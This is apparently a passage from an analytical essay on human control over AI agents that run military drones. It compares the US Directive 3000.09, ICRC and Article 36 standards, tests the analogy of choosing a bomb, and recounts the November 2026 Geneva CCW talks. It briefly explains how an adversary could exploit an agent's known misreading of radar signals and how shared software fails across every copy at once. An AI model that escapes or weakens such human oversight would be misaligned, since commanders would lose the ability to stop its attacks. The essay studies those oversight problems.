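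US policy refers instead to "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires that a weapon's design let its commanders and operators exercise that judgment. American officials have explained that this need not mean manual control of the weapon, and that judgment about how, when, where and why to use it can be enough. The directive also calls for realistic testing, and for new tests after changes that affect how a system behaves. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended should stop or ask for further instructions.

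The table applies these standards to a commander whose only powers are to choose a drone's software and replace it.

| Standard | What it asks for | What choosing achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Predictable and reliable technology | She can prefer the most predictable agent, if the menu includes one that is good enough |
| Article 36 | Accurate information for the user | Choosing supplies none, so she depends on tests and on what vendors disclose |
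| Article 36 | Timely judgement and intervention | Switching helps only if she notices in time and the next agent behaves differently |
| ICRC | No autonomous attacks on people | She fails if every agent on the menu makes them |
| ICRC | Limits on targets, duration, area and scale | She can pick an agent with suitable limits built in, but can't set new ones |
| ICRC | Supervision and the power to turn the weapon off | She needs the option to run none, since replacing one agent with another doesn't end an attack |
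| US directive | Appropriate levels of human judgement | Her choice can count as judgement, but she doesn't decide when, where or why to attack |

The US standard is the easiest of the three for her to come close to meeting, partly because "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the situation. The ICRC's is the hardest, because meeting it requires limits on each use, which a choice of software doesn't supply. The CCA operator who orders each shot would come much closer to meeting all three than the commander in the table, regardless of who had chosen the software.

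### The commander who picks a bomb

A serious objection to judging the commander so harshly is that choosing an agent can be an exercise of control, just as choosing a bomb can. Armies have always chosen among finished weapons. Someone who picks a bomb can't retrain it, explain her purpose to it or, if it is unguided, change its course after release. She still controls its use, and her choice matters in law. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing its means and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.

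Her control depends on knowing roughly what the bomb will do. Weapons planners describe accuracy by the *circular error probable*, the radius around the aim point within which half the bombs land. If the misses follow a bell curve in every direction, the chance that a bomb lands farther away than a distance r is

0.5^((r / circular error probable)²)

A bomb with a circular error probable of 10 metres has about a 6% chance of missing by more than 20 metres and about a 0.2% chance of missing by more than 30 metres. A commander doesn't know where the bomb will fall, but she can judge the risk to a house 30 metres from the target. If the risk is too high, she can pick a more accurate bomb or call off the attack.

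She also picks the target, the time and the place, which the analogy tends to leave out. A bomb's predictability is useful to her because she decides where to drop it. Someone who chooses only which type of bomb her air force carries, while other people decide where the bombs fall, doesn't control the attacks. An overseer with a menu of agents is closer to this second person. The insurance manager picks A without deciding which claims it receives, and a commander who picks Hivemind but leaves the targets to it has likewise given up most of what makes the bomber's choice a form of control.

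A landmine is mechanically simple, and an engineer can predict exactly what will happen when somebody steps on it, but whoever lays it can't predict who that will be or in which year. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, for reasons unrelated to software complexity. Similarly, an AI agent could behave the same way in every test and still have unpredictable effects if it runs for long enough in a changing environment.

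Modern missiles fall between the bomb and the agent. The AIM-120, which both CCA drones have fired, steers itself with its own radar in the last part of its flight. Few people would say a pilot loses control of an attack when she launches one, because she has picked the target and the missile flies for a short time towards a place she knows about.

### When an agent is predictable enough

People who think the analogy can extend to agents can argue that control requires predictable effects rather than a simple weapon, and that a commander can make an agent's effects predictable by restricting its job. Suppose a drone may attack only large warships, inside a marked area of open sea, for the next 20 minutes, and must turn back if it sees anything that doesn't fit. Its maker has frozen the software, and independent testers have run it through thousands of similar cases. The commander then knows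 about as much about the drone as she would about a bomb, including a tested estimate of how often it goes wrong. Nobody asks her to know in detail how a missile's guidance system works, so it seems unfair to demand that she understand every calculation inside the agent.

The opposite answer is that the statistics mean something different for an agent. A failure rate from tests predicts failures in use only if the tests resemble the use. An enemy tries to make sure that they don't. Wind doesn't look for the conditions in which a bomb misses by the most, but an opponent who learns that an agent misreads a certain radar signal will produce that signal as often as possible. A fault that appeared in one test in 3,000 could then appear in most attacks. (Enemies also jam guided bombs, so the contrast is one of degree.)

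Copies of an agent can also fail together. If each of 100 bombs has an independent 1% chance of going astray, on average one will, and it is very unlikely that more than five will. If 100 drones run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that it mistakes a type of civilian aircraft for a military one, the expected number of failures is also one, but there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 100 do. Replacing the software after the first mistake would help only if somebody noticed the mistake before the other 99 drones met such an aircraft.

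The supporters' answer is convincing for the drone over open sea, because the limits on the drone leave little for an enemy to exploit or for the commander to guess about. It is much weaker for an agent that searches a city for days and receives an update each week. How convincing the answer is depends less on how clever the agent is than on whether the tests cover the situations it can meet, how quickly a person can stop it, and how many copies would share a mistake. If the commander can only choose the software, she must rely on its maker or on other officers to impose the limits.

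### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have debated limits on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty whose members decide by consensus. Their seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Two days later, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned that states must act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

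Before the conference, supporters of a treaty had differed mainly over speed. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with the draft due by the end of the talks. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a resolution on the subject. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

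The talks required consensus, so that majority was not enough. They ended early on Saturday 21 November, after a night of negotiation, with a result that Ziegler (2026) called minimal in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The 128 parties gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The mandate calls for states "to elaborate by consensus", according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

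The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that states hadn't agreed to start negotiating a treaty immediately.

Even a binding treaty might not apply to the drone that changed agents in February. Jurist cites UN guidance that defines autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The CCA drones fall outside that definition as long as a person orders every shot. If the Air Force dropped that rule, the choice of mission software would matter much more in determining whom the drones attack. The shared standard would let the Air Force make the change without building a new aircraft.

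The expert group already has a working text. A 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining "judgement", the word the United States prefers, with "control", the word campaigners use. It also included limits on targets, duration, area and scale, much like the ICRC's. A commander who could only choose among agents would struggle to meet those limits, but "context-appropriate" could be read to mean that a well-tested agent on a short mission needs little further control. The group has until the end of 2028 to agree on what the phrase requires, and any of the 128 parties can block the result.
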